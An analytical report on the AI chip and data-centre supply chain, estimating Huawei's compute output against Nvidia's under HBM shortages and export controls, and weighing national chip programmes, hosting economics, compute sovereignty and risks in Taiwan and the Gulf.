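China has tried harder than any other country to make its own AI chips, because US export controls leave it little choice. In 2026 its leading chip designer, Huawei, will still produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea and European countries are each paying for part of the supply chain, but none of them plans to make every part at home.

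### How much compute can Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates a company's output by multiplying the number of chips it makes by the rated speed of each. Huawei is behind on both counts, and the two gaps multiply:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total compute | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |

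Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out other American designers. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped more than twice as much compute in Google's TPUs as Huawei will make all year.

HBM is what limits Huawei at present. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory Huawei could find for them:

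- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, with slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or got from smugglers
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which 240,000 have Chinese HBM and 80,000 have smuggled HBM

Huawei's 950 chip is newer than its 910C but slower, with only 0.5 times the rated speed of an H100, compared with about 0.8 times for the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out this decline in Huawei's roadmap. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's process is less mature, and a single defect can ruin a die, so Huawei probably shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to reduce the silicon lost to each defect.

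Huawei also designed the 950PR around the memory shortage. A model first processes a request (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, then generates the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends mostly on fast memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

### When the foreign memory runs out

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

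SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projects that CXMT's monthly wafer capacity for HBM will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these projections in its model. Other Chinese chip designers will compete for this memory, so Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of it in 2026 and 65% in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of the nearly 100 million Nvidia would make.

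That 1% leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use no HBM at all. For 2026, adding them to the chips with Chinese HBM gives:

- (750,000 + 240,000) × 0.5 ≈ 500,000 H100e
- 500,000 ÷ 23 million ≈ 2%

Chinese memory of all kinds can therefore support about twice the headline share, but about three quarters of that compute would be in 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poor at decode.

News since October suggests that even the estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the type in most current AI chips, although only 20% to 30% of its output worked. About 70% of SK Hynix's output works, so it would get two to three times as many good chips from the same silicon. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision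 to China's memory shortage, since a company with better options would normally fix its process first. In late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). In December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to bring their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*).

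The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic, putting China one product generation behind in HBM. That may be right about the technology, but a company can master a design years before it can make enough chips. *Escape Velocity* also dates CXMT's shipments of HBM3E equivalents to 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a company that was only preparing to start production in late October.

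Smuggling high-bandwidth memory would raise Huawei's output but not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which smugglers bring Huawei ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. Huawei's output would rise to the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggling would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

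### Why more memory will not be enough

By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will start to matter more than the shortage of memory. Epoch AI splits the gap in output into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Counting only Chinese HBM on Huawei's side, Nvidia's advantage is:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

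China's new memory factories reduce the first factor almost sevenfold, but Nvidia's better chips more than triple the second. These figures depend on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose final specifications are uncertain. Nvidia is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it has considered giving the chip much less than first planned.

Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Chinese chips mainly because TSMC has extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and SMIC does not. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. SMIC can fit more transistors into the same area with older lithography machines by patterning each layer several times, but every extra pass slows production and raises costs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype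 EUV machine, which generated the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to change SMIC's position until after 2030.

Huawei's main answer is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. It plans to use the technique in AI chips from 2030, after several years of practice on phone chips. Epoch AI illustrates why it is starting small. Suppose that 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects, the share of working dies at 800 square millimetres would be:

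0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

A two-layer stack needs two good dies. If the manufacturer doesn't test the dies before stacking them, about half of the phone stacks work, but only 1% to 2% of the large ones do, before counting bonding failures. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

Huawei is more competitive in large systems. It plans to connect 8,192 chips in one high-speed network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. But the chips cannot all exchange data at full speed, so the benefit depends on software that keeps the heaviest data traffic between neighbouring chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

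Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on rated speed. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's by bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar, if it sells for about $20,000 as Epoch AI assumes. A customer who wants to run finished models and cannot buy from Nvidia could do reasonably well with Huawei's chips, but there won't be many to buy.

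In a deliberately generous estimate, Epoch AI projects that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year in 2030 if China increases its HBM wafer capacity 18-fold from the end of 2026. That would be far more than Huawei makes today, but still less than the 23 million that Nvidia is making in 2026.

### What became of China's $295 billion plan?

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. State telecoms companies would run most of the sites and link them into a single network by 2028. The anonymous sources said details could change.

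Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the $295 billion figure to a press conference in January 2025. It also compares the plan's roughly $60 billion a year with the $760 billion that American hyperscalers were due to spend in 2026. But the plan excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to Bloomberg.

Officials have since published a bigger figure. In August the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, put new direct investment in the national computing network at 4 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, according to 华龙网's *4万亿算力网开建 国产算力生态加速成型* (2026). That is about $590 billion at Bloomberg's exchange rate, or $118 billion a year. The agency also warned against everyone rushing in at once.

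The source of the funding is less clear than it seemed in June. Bloomberg's sources expected most of the 2 trillion yuan to come from government bonds and state funds. Nine days later an NDRC spokesman said market forces would be decisive, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), on the wider infrastructure programme, also forecasts that companies will finance most of the computing. A company spending its own money has more reason to ask for Nvidia chips than a state operator under orders to buy Chinese ones.

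The 80% target remains unconfirmed. In September the industry ministry told data-centre builders to do more to accommodate Chinese AI chips, but the measures described in *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (吴, 2026) include no percentage. A roadmap from late November promotes the large-scale adoption of high-end chips, according to *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* (Ma, 2026).

Huawei could probably meet an 80% target for a 2-trillion-yuan plan, because the plan is small. If servers and networks take the same share of the cost as in American data centres, they account for about $200 billion. Suppose that 80% of this goes entirely on Ascend chips at $20,000 each, which overstates the number because servers contain much else:

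$160 billion ÷ $20,000 = 8 million chips, or 1.6 million a year

Huawei is making about that many in 2026. It would have to keep doing so without the foreign-made memory it now uses, and without selling to anyone else.

The industry ministry has also set a 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Reaching the target by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 40% a year. If the target counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s. That would be less than 5% of the world's AI compute even if world capacity reached only 80 GW and chips became just 30% more efficient each year. China has roughly 8.5%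 today, so the ministry either expects to beat the target easily or is planning for a long shortage of chips.

### Do export controls preserve a lead or speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The United States restricts China's access to finished chips, HBM and the tools that make them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules on finished chips. It began to review sales of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The more powerful Blackwell chips remained blocked. Sales of a chip model to China must stay below half of its American sales, and the US government takes a 25% cut. Controls on HBM have applied since the start of 2025. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not licensed the sale.

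Epoch AI found that export controls do not cover the machines that bond wafers and dies together to stack chips, though they do cover some of the tools for making vertical connections through the silicon. This gap probably helped persuade Huawei to bet on LogicFolding.

The best evidence that the controls work comes from Huawei's own chips. A teardown of the 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, all of which the controls are meant to keep from Huawei. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024, according to Epoch AI. When it had to rely more on Chinese suppliers, it produced a slower chip and used inferior memory in half of its units. SemiAnalysis reached a similar view in 2025 and also recommended sanctions on the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production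 boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Its view isn't independent support for Epoch AI's memory estimate, which uses SemiAnalysis's projections.

Critics of the controls also have strong evidence. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. Jensen Huang has given much higher shares for the earlier years, so the size of the fall depends on how the market is defined, but its direction is clear. Epoch AI thinks that feedback from Chinese developers could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, partly because those developers may share more about their models with Huawei than American developers do with Nvidia.

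By June 2026, months after the United States had agreed to H200 sales to China, no shipments had begun. Bloomberg saw this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in local chips. In May a Chinese security agency had cleared nine types of Chinese AI chips for wider use. Beijing is giving up a lot of compute by going without H200s. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so a million of them would provide more compute than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

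This episode supports the critics' view that years of restrictions have turned China from a willing customer into a determined competitor. It also supports the case for restrictions, because it suggests that selling more chips would not win back the market, at least while Beijing prefers to protect Huawei.

It is hard to know how much of China's effort the export controls caused. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and adopted self-sufficiency targets in 2015, long before the broad controls of October 2022, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway. But without the controls, its AI companies would have bought far fewer Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

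The export controls affect Huawei in opposite ways, though they are often debated as a single policy. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on HBM and lithography machines stops it from making enough chips to serve them. Washington could allow more sales of finished chips while still holding back Chinese manufacturing, or do the reverse. The evidence is much stronger for the controls on memory and tools, because they limit how many chips Huawei can make and therefore sell. The case for banning finished chips depends on how valuable a lead in compute is over the next few years. A government that expects the most important advances in AI before 2030 should care more about denying China compute now than about Huawei's software in 2035.

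Losing sales in China costs Nvidia less in the short run than it appears to. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Nvidia can make, so most of the chips it doesn't sell in China go to buyers elsewhere. The larger risk comes later, if supply catches up with demand and Huawei's software has matured by then. Nvidia could then face a rival in every country that wants an alternative to American suppliers.

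### What are other countries buying?

No other government has attempted anything as broad as China's programme. Most other governments are paying for one stage of production, often run by a foreign company.

| Programme | Cost | First output | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, United States | $165 billion planned, with up to $6.6 billion in federal grants | Late 2024 | Advanced logic dies, with packaging later |
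| Rapidus, Japan | Over ¥7 trillion (about $45 billion) by fiscal 2031, much of it public | Prototype in 2025, volume planned for 2027 | A possible second source of advanced logic dies |
| ESMC Dresden, under the EU Chips Act | Over €10 billion, half of it German state aid | Planned for late 2027 | Chips for cars and industry |
| SK Hynix M15X, South Korea | Over ₩20 trillion (about $14 billion), from the company | Planned for 2026 | HBM |
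| Advance market commitment, Britain | Up to £100 million | No fixed date | A first customer for British AI chip designs |

TSMC Arizona is the most advanced of these in practice. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made there, but its dies still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged into finished chips. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion plant nearby, due to open in early 2028, and TSMC plans packaging plants of its own. Micron is expanding memory production in the United States and intends to package HBM there too. If all of this succeeds, the United States will be able to make every main part of an AI chip by the early 2030s, using Dutch EUV machines. It would still not be able to make enough chips, since TSMC expects Arizona to provide only about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced processes.

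Rapidus, a company that the Japanese government and eight large firms launched in 2022, is a much bigger gamble. Japan had stopped competing in advanced logic many years earlier, and Rapidus is trying to enter with two-nanometre chips, using technology from IBM. Rapidus showed working transistors in July 2025. But TSMC improves its processes by making enormous numbers of chips for customers such as Apple and Nvidia, and Rapidus has no such customers. In late 2025 the government planned to bring its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027. Even if the factory works, Japan would still need to import HBM.

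The EU Chips Act, in force since 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. Intel then cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, the most advanced that Europe had attracted under the plan. The Dresden factory, in which TSMC holds 70%, is going ahead. It may be a good investment, since in 2021 European carmakers ran short of the kind of chips it will make, but its processes are too old for leading AI chips, so it will not add to Europe's supply of AI compute.

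South Korea already makes HBM, which most other countries lack. SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's supply in 2025, and Samsung makes much of the rest. The companies pay for most of their factories from profits, so maintaining Korea's position costs its government little. Korea still depends on foreign suppliers, however. SK Hynix needs EUV machines from ASML, and TSMC makes the bottom layer of its latest HBM. Both Korean companies also have factories in China, whose output Downing counts as part of China's memory production, and they need American permission to equip them.

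In November 2025, Britain committed £100 million to buying AI chips from British start-ups, less than 1% of what SK Hynix's factory costs. The government risks little money because it will pay only if the chips meet an agreed standard. Graphcore, a Bristol company with a promising AI chip design, raised about $700 million but won few large customers and sold itself to Japan's SoftBank in 2024. A £100 million order could help a company like that finish a product, but could not pay for the years of software development and the repeat orders it would need afterwards.

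### Is a factory or a specialist niche the better investment?

A fab's building lasts for decades, and the fab is hard to copy. China's experience shows that money alone will not reproduce TSMC's skills. Intel also fell behind TSMC, despite having money, experienced engineers and access to EUV machines.

How much one fab helps a country build the next depends on who owns it. Making chips helps TSMC's engineers find defects and raise yields, which attracts more customers. TSMC keeps most of that knowledge and develops its newest processes in Taiwan. Its production in Arizona gives the United States a safer source of chips, but not TSMC's lead. Rapidus would keep its knowledge in Japan, but it has to win its first large customers before it can benefit from the same cycle.

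A specialist niche can be harder to copy and much cheaper to hold. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV. Its machines improve because every leading fab uses them, and a rival would have to persuade those fabs to risk their production on unproven machines. Less famous companies also hold strong positions. Austria's EV Group makes the wafer bonders that LogicFolding needs most, and the Dutch company Besi leads in machines that bond single dies to wafers.

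Governments can seldom create such a position from scratch, since most of these companies spent decades building theirs. They can pay for research, help suppliers grow and stop foreign rivals from buying them. They can also weaken a supplier's position by restricting its exports too readily. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. If the Netherlands restricted exports of Besi's machines to China, Huawei would be slowed in the late 2020s, but Besi would lose its largest growing market and Naura would gain customers it could not otherwise win.

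A niche also provides no compute by itself. The Netherlands could stop production of the world's best chips within a few years by withholding machines and parts, but it has no guaranteed supply of those chips. It would have to bargain for them with the United States, whose companies make essential components of ASML's machines. A niche is still a better prospect for a middle-sized country than a full domestic supply chain, which China has not managed to build despite a far larger market and budget.

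### What would a disruption in Taiwan do?

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge logic dies and packages nearly all advanced AI chips. It also imports more than 95% of its energy, so a blockade could stop its fabs even if they weren't damaged.

At the present rate of growth, the world's AI compute would rise from about 55 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 137 million a year later. If Taiwan shipped nothing in 2027, almost all of that increase would disappear:

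55 ÷ 137 ≈ 40%

The world would end the year with about 40% of the compute it had expected. Chips made in Arizona could not fill the gap while they still needed packaging in Taiwan. Huawei's output of about 1 million H100e would equal little more than 1% of the missing compute. A war would also probably cut China off from many of the foreign chemicals, parts and tools its factories use.

A disruption would also reverse the usual argument against holding a large stock of chips. If a country had 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and bought no more chips, its share would normally fall to 4% in a year. If nobody else could buy chips either, it would keep about 10%, and its old chips would be worth more than it paid for them. This is a reason to keep old chips running, though not a good enough reason to buy chips that nobody will use.

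The HBM that China stockpiled in a few months of 2024 supported much of Huawei's production for two years. Few countries could do the same, because HBM is useless without logic dies and a packaging plant. For most, the main protection is production elsewhere, which takes years to build. At the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab, a country that wants an alternative supply by 2030 has to back a fab and a packaging plant by early 2027.

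## What does a country gain by hosting AI data centres?

A country that cannot make AI chips can still host them by offering land, electricity and quick permits. Governments including those of Japan and the United Arab Emirates are competing to host them. Most of the evidence is about what a data centre earns for its owner, which can be very different from what the host country gains.

### What is a site worth to its owner?

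Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They assumed that a hyperscaler pays for the site in cash, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. They calculated the site's value as twelve years of revenue minus costs and taxes, plus a resale value of eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, all discounted at 6% a year. They estimated that the site would be worth about $10 billion in the United States.

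Time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average of two estimates, one for sites that wait for the grid and one for sites that start on their own gas generators. The American figure has the best support. In Epoch AI's records of 20 large American projects, sites with their own power took 13 months on average and sites on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30, partly because queues have lengthened. The evidence for other countries is thin. India's grid estimate of 39 months relies mostly on two projects by one company, and the UAE's timeline relies largely on one campus that has not opened yet.

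The model gives these losses for the American site:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Hot climate raises cooling needs | $60 million |

Building costs hardly affect the ranking, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the investment and cost about the same everywhere. Building is much cheaper in India than in the United States, but India still ranks lower because construction takes longer there.

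Once the site is full, it earns nearly $200 million a month. That figure implies about 39,000 GPUs, rented at $10 an hour for 70% of the time:

39,000 × $10 × 0.7 × 730 hours ≈ $199 million

A year's delay therefore postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller than that because the owner also buys the chips a year later and still earns the money eventually. Discounting the whole project by one more year comes close to the published figure:

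$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

### Does time still matter most if chips earn less?

If a year's delay costs a fixed percentage of the site's value, the loss is smaller when the site is worth less. That value depends heavily on the assumed price of $10 an hour. In May 2026 the lowest advertised price for a GB200 without a long contract was $10.50 an hour, and large customers who commit for years pay less.

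Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%, because costs stay the same. So each dollar on the hourly price changes the value by roughly $1.7 billion. If that holds over a wider range, and a year's delay always costs 5.5% of the value, the results are:

| Starting price per GPU-hour | Value of the site | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $13.4 billion | $740 million |
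| $10 | $10 billion | $550 million |
| $8 | $6.6 billion | $360 million |
| $6 | $3.2 billion | $180 million |

Doubling electricity prices would cost the owner about $441 million at any of these compute prices. If compute rents for less than about $8.80 an hour, that is more than the owner would lose from a year's delay. Below about $7.70, losing state tax incentives would also cost more than the delay. The finding that time matters most therefore depends on compute being scarce, and it could stop holding if the price of compute fell by only 12%.

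Electricity prices also differ between countries by more than the doubling in the table. British industry pays about three times the American price. In the model, tripling the American site's electricity price would cost it about $880 million, as much as a delay of a year and a half.

However, the model leaves out what an AI developer loses when a rival trains a better AI system first. A year's delay could cost such a developer far more than $543 million.

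The country ranking is even less certain. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, with Finland, Canada and India next and Germany last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building nine months faster would put it first. The model also assumes that a chip earns the same revenue in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips, prices in most of the countries fell within a 10% band, and South Korea's were 23% higher. A 10% difference in revenue changes a site's value by about 17%, almost five times the UAE's lead over the United States.

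### What does the host get?

Much of the money spent on a data centre immediately leaves the host country. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site with 87 megawatts of IT load costs about $3.3 billion. About $2.3 billion of that goes to servers and network equipment, nearly all of which most countries import. Local builders and electrical suppliers can compete for the other $1 billion.

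AI data centres create few permanent jobs. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but only about 100 would work there full-time once it was finished.

Tax could bring in more if the host didn't waive it through incentives. A government that can speed up permits could offer that instead. If an American state got a site running a year sooner and withdrew its tax incentives in return, the developer would gain about $543 million from the earlier start and lose about $338 million in incentives, leaving it about $205 million better off. At a compute price of $8 an hour, that net gain would almost disappear, so developers are more likely to accept such a deal while compute is scarce.

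India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. American owners would still owe American tax on their worldwide profits, so some of the tax India gives up may go to the US Treasury.

Hosting data centres could also protect a country's tax revenue in the longer term. If AI moves income from workers to companies, a country with no AI companies or data centres could lose income tax and gain no other revenue to replace it. Hosting would help only if companies reported the profits in the host country, and multinationals have some freedom to report them elsewhere.

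Low latency is a smaller benefit, because it matters mainly for services such as industrial robots and live translation.

### Who can switch it off?

Like Norway with the Nscale site, a host government controls the building but not the supply of new chips. Owners and model developers have powers of their own:

| Who | What they can do at once | What they can do over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Inspect the site, enforce data laws, cut the power or seize the equipment | Refuse new permits and grid connections |
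| Owner | Choose the customers and set the prices | Put the next set of chips elsewhere |
| Government of the chip designer's country | Order its own cloud companies to drop a customer | Block replacement chips |
| Model developer | Withdraw the model | Stop updating it |

The owner's home country may also be able to obtain the data. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

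Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large host countries to members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. A host's position is weaker than an oil exporter's, however. An exporter can cut production and sell the oil later, but a government that shut down an American company's data centre could do it only once, and would then struggle to get more chips. The threat is most useful in a crisis that the host expects to end before its hardware is out of date.

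Hosting can also expose a country to attack. In March 2026, Iran's state news agency claimed that Iranian forces had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it supported the American military.

### Should a government own compute, share it or rent it?

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) recommends a mix of three kinds of compute: sovereign, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic, which companies run in Britain; and international, which partners provide from abroad. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) backs this approach, arguing that Britain lacks the money, land and energy to compete in training frontier models but still needs enough capacity at home to deploy AI. Some health, financial and security data may be too sensitive to send abroad, and essential services have to keep running if a foreign supplier fails.

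These are good reasons for a reserve, but they don't justify owning a large part of the nation's compute. In McKinsey's middle projection, the British public sector accounts for only about 4% of the country's AI demand in 2035. Owning compute also protects a government from a ban on chip sales only until its chips wear out, and only if it has models it can run without permission, which in practice means open-weight models.

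Sharing compute with allies offers more scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies led by the United States. A coalition that included American allies and India would generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and a blackout or an attack in one country would disable only part of its compute. But they acknowledge that if compute runs short in a crisis, providers may have to ration it, even if nobody wants to harm the countries that lose out.

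The United States can change its terms of access quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips, with Poland and Portugal in a lower tier than Germany and France, although all four belong to NATO and the EU. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. An ally would therefore be safer with a contractual share of particular data centres than with a general promise of access, though American law could still override the contract if an American company ran the centres.

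Renting is the quickest option and the easiest to reverse, but it is expensive for steady work. At $10 an hour, one GB200 costs $87,600 for a year of continuous use. On the figures above, buying that GPU and building its share of a data centre costs about $85,000:

$3.3 billion ÷ 39,000 ≈ $85,000

Long rental contracts are cheaper than this, and an owner also pays for staff and electricity and risks being left with outdated chips. Even so, a government that is sure it will use a chip day and night for several years should probably buy it. Renting makes more sense when the demand may never arrive, because the customer can stop paying. It is a poor choice for hospitals and emergency services, which could not cope with suddenly losing access.

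### Europe's gigafactories and the 15% proposal

In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories, large computing centres to be built with public and private money. That month OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips. By December the site was running about 100,000 GB200s, and the Commission had still not asked for formal bids.

The EU finally opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, worth €30 billion, on 30 July 2026. It hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. About €1 billion of the total is committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026).

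If all €30 billion (about $34 billion) goes into construction, it will pay for roughly 0.9 GW of IT load, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates. Split evenly across seven sites, that is under 130 MW each, less than Abilene was running at the end of 2025.

The Commission wants the sites to open by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That leaves about two years to choose the winners, obtain permits and build, while a typical American project takes two years once it has its permits. Mistral, a French AI company, has put billions into its own data centres in France and Sweden. European organisations could own the sites under either approach, but the chips would still be American.

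Europe 2031 proposes a far larger build-out, which would give Europe 15% of the world's AI data-centre capacity and take about 55 GW by 2031. The paper's database of announced projects suggests that Europe will have almost 21 GW by then, up from about 2 GW at the end of 2026, which would keep its share near 5%. Chip factories are already working close to their limit, so the extra capacity would leave less for other regions. Europe 2031 estimates that the American share would be about nine percentage points lower than otherwise, and China's about 1.5 points lower.

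In a critique on Substack, Frederike calculates that 55 GW of data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. That assumes every site runs at full capacity. At the 68% that data centres averaged in 2025, they would use about 330 terawatt-hours, which is still a very large amount to add in five years. Going from 2 to 55 GW would also cost about $2 trillion at today's prices, about sixty times the gigafactory budget.

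Frederike's more important objection is about who would benefit. Europe 2031 proposes that Europe build data centres with American cloud companies and negotiate guaranteed access to American frontier models in return. Europe is already at a disadvantage on electricity prices, grid access and permits, so it would have to offer tax breaks and looser rules to attract those companies. It would then run American models on American companies' hardware, at prices those companies set. The middle-sized countries that are supposed to bargain alongside Europe would compete with it for the same chips.

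The guarantees look weak too. In the scenario itself, the United States halves Europe's compute allocation in 2029 because compute is scarce. Frederike argues that the United States would keep such a guarantee only as long as it gave up nothing by doing so.

The case against the proposal also has gaps. Not all of Europe is slow, and Finland comes just behind the United States in the Carnegie ranking. If access to the best models turns out to decide which economies grow, paying American companies for it may be better than going without. But a government can learn more about whether access matters that much before it commits $2 trillion. Faster permits and grid connections would help under either view, and would benefit European owners as well as American ones.

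### The Gulf after the Iran war

The UAE builds data centres quickly largely because it can order its state-owned utilities to put AI first. Its main project is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company that the country's national security adviser controls. To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

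*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings are complete. They will hold 200 megawatts but are only entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE and US governments announced the campus in May 2025, so if the chips are running by March 2027, the project will have matched the 22-month estimate despite a war.

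Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after American and Israeli air strikes in early 2026. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened the Abu Dhabi campus, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

The Straits Times, citing anonymous sources, reports that the UAE is now likely to spread the rest of the project across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 says that work is going as planned. Splitting up the campus would make the largest training runs harder but have little effect on inference.

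Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of the war's effect on a site in the UAE:

- After a short war, with a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs and insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year, the site is worth 1.7% less than an American one.
- After a long war, with a one-year delay, 20% higher building costs and insurance at 1%, it is worth 7.8% less, and the UAE falls to sixth place.

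Insurance may cost far more than this. The same paper cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to 5% of the insured value. At that rate, insuring a $3.3 billion site would cost $165 million a year. If the rate lasted for twelve years, it would reduce the site's value by about $1.4 billion, or 14%. Insurers will probably charge less once the region is calmer, but a single year at 5% would cost almost as much as the moderate server tariff.

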